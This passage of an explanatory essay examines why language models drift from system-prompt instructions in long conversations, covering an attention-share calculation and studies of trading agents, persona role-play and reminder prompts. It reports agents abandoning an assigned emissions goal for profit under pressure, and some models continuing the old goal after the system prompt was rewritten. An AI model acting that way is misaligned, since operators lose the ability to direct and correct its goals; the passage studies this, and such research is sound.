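The third column shows how a model could compensate. A head keeps half of its attention on the instruction if the instruction's score advantage grows by 2.3 points for every tenfold increase in length. The formula allows this, since queries can change as the conversation goes on, and training on long texts may teach a model to do it.

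An instruction with a small share of the attention can still have a large effect. The last column is calculated for a case where the instruction's 50 values all point in one direction, the other values point in random directions, and every value has length 1. The random values mostly cancel, and the length of their sum grows only with $\sqrt n$. At 100,000 tokens, the instruction has 1 percent of the attention but still contributes about three times as much to the head's output as all the other values combined. Real values aren't random, so those from a long conversation in English could easily add up to a strong push towards English. We can't tell from the attention weights alone which of these happens.

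A falling share of attention may therefore cause a model to stop following an instruction, but not necessarily. To find out whether it does, we have to look at what models do in long conversations.

### Agents that drift from their goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models run the portfolio of a fictional investment firm. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the firm's holdings low. News articles and e-mails then pushed the agent towards an opposing goal, such as profit, without telling it to change its goal. They measured drift as the drop in the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, compared with its investments without this pressure. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

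All four models, which date from 2024, drifted under a system prompt that only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. A more forceful prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift in every case.

In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to pursue profit first, as a means to its real goal, and then return to low emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the worse the agents did at switching back. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made no purchases that counted as drift even after more than 90,000 tokens, although in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few of its old holdings. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds.

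The researchers conclude that distance from the instruction isn't an important factor in the drift. They replaced the first phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. If distance caused the drift, this message should have had the same effect, but drift was much lower on almost every measure and grew little with length.

This is good evidence against distance alone, but weaker evidence against competition for attention. In the calculation above, the higher a token's score, the more attention it takes from the instruction. A meaningless repeated token may score far lower than the tokens in real e-mails and trades, so a hundred thousand repeats might barely reduce the instruction's share.

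Arike and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the agent copies the pattern of its own earlier behaviour. To test it, they kept the user's messages from the first phase but replaced everything the agent had said and done with random strings. Agents with more random strings in their history did worse afterwards, and the models that had drifted most before also tended to do worst here. Most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

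Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, provide stronger support. They repeated the trading test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. All these models kept to the goal over 30 rounds of pressure, apart from small fluctuations. Each model then took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 rounds. The goal was still in the system prompt, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before acting generally recognised the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

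Both tests had the same number of rounds since the instruction, but they differed in whether the history showed an agent following the goal or ignoring it. So a long history can also help an agent follow its instruction, if the agent has followed it so far. Similarly, an early slip into English could make further English more likely.

In another test, Menon and colleagues let an agent pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The version of Claude that reasons first also adapted well.

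The two models that kept pursuing profit didn't act on the new instruction, which was at the start of the prompt, and still followed the old one, which was no longer there. Changing the instruction also means recomputing the cache for the whole conversation, so the old instruction's entries and their traces in later entries were gone too. The old goal could survive only in the text of the later messages and in the agent's record of its own trades, and deleting a goal from the system prompt leaves both in place.

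Some drift may come from unclear instructions. When the researchers told agents explicitly that the budget included shares they already held, GPT-5-mini went from imperfect to consistent adherence, while the other models changed little.

### Does drift keep growing?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that a model's drift from its instructions levels off, although we might expect it to keep growing if an instruction's share of attention falls with every message. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B rules such as "exactly three bullet points" and a formal tone, then made requests that increasingly conflicted with those rules. They also had the models play customers in simulated shop and airline conversations. At each turn, they compared a model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference for behaviour that fits the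 goal.

The difference from GPT-4.1 moved up and down but didn't keep growing. To estimate the level at which it settled, the researchers fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next. With $D_t$ for the difference at turn $t$,

$$D_{t+1}-D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}.$$

If $b$ is negative, the difference tends to shrink when it is above $D^*=-a/b$ and grow when it is below. For Llama 3.1 8B in the simulated conversations, $D^*$ was 20.4. It fell to 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7.

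These results count against the idea that a model inevitably gets worse with every turn. But a negative $b$ doesn't show that anything pulls the model back to its goal. It also appears when the difference varies randomly around a fixed level, because an unusually high value is then likely to precede a lower one. Nor does a stable difference from GPT-4.1 show that a model follows the rules, since a model that broke them at the first turn and kept breaking them would also have one. The conversations were also short, with eight turns in the test with formatting rules, so the results don't rule out a slow decline over 100,000 tokens.

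Restating the goal also reduces drift in newer models, but doesn't eliminate it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Other instances of the models rated how strongly the student's symptoms showed. Repeating the full description of the student from time to time reduced the estimated rate of drift by 35 to 38 percent.

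A two-sentence reminder to follow the description in the system prompt reduced it by 22 to 27 percent. The reminder didn't say what the student was like, so to act more like the student, the model had to get the details from the original description or from the conversation so far. The information was evidently still available, but the model had been using it too little.

The most effective method, which reduced drift by 87 percent, was a short instruction that another model wrote after checking which symptoms had become too weak or too strong. This instruction gave the model new information about its mistakes, so the result doesn't show how well the model could read the original description. Each of these messages stayed in the context for only one reply, and the fixed schedule used just three of them in 14 replies, so some of the remaining drift may have come from the replies in between.

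### Is falling attention to blame?

Leins and colleagues trace the attention explanation to a 2024 paper by Li and others, who found that models began to lose their instructions within eight rounds of conversation and suggested falling attention as a contributing cause. Leins and colleagues also list other possible causes. Patel and others (2026) argue that transformers lack a way to strengthen their focus on a task as distractions accumulate. Training also rewards agreeable and socially expected answers, which can draw a model away from an unusual role. We can add that the model may be copying its earlier behaviour, or the instructions may be ambiguous.

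Several of these causes can operate together. For example, a history full of profitable trades takes attention away from an instruction to reduce emissions and also provides a pattern to copy. But falling attention alone doesn't explain why a model keeps to its goal after 30 rounds of its own history and abandons it after 30 rounds of another model's. Copying explains this directly, but it doesn't explain as well why an agent starts to drift when its history contains only correct behaviour. In that case, pressure from the e-mails or a habit from training seems more likely.

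An experiment could separate the effect of falling attention from other causes of drift by keeping the text of a long conversation fixed and changing only the attention weight on the instruction. According to Leins and colleagues, Li and others designed a version of softmax that guarantees the system prompt a minimum share of attention however long the conversation becomes. Testing such a method on the agents that took over from GPT-4o mini would show whether they return to their goal when the instruction gets more weight, or keep drifting because the record of earlier trades still outweighs it.
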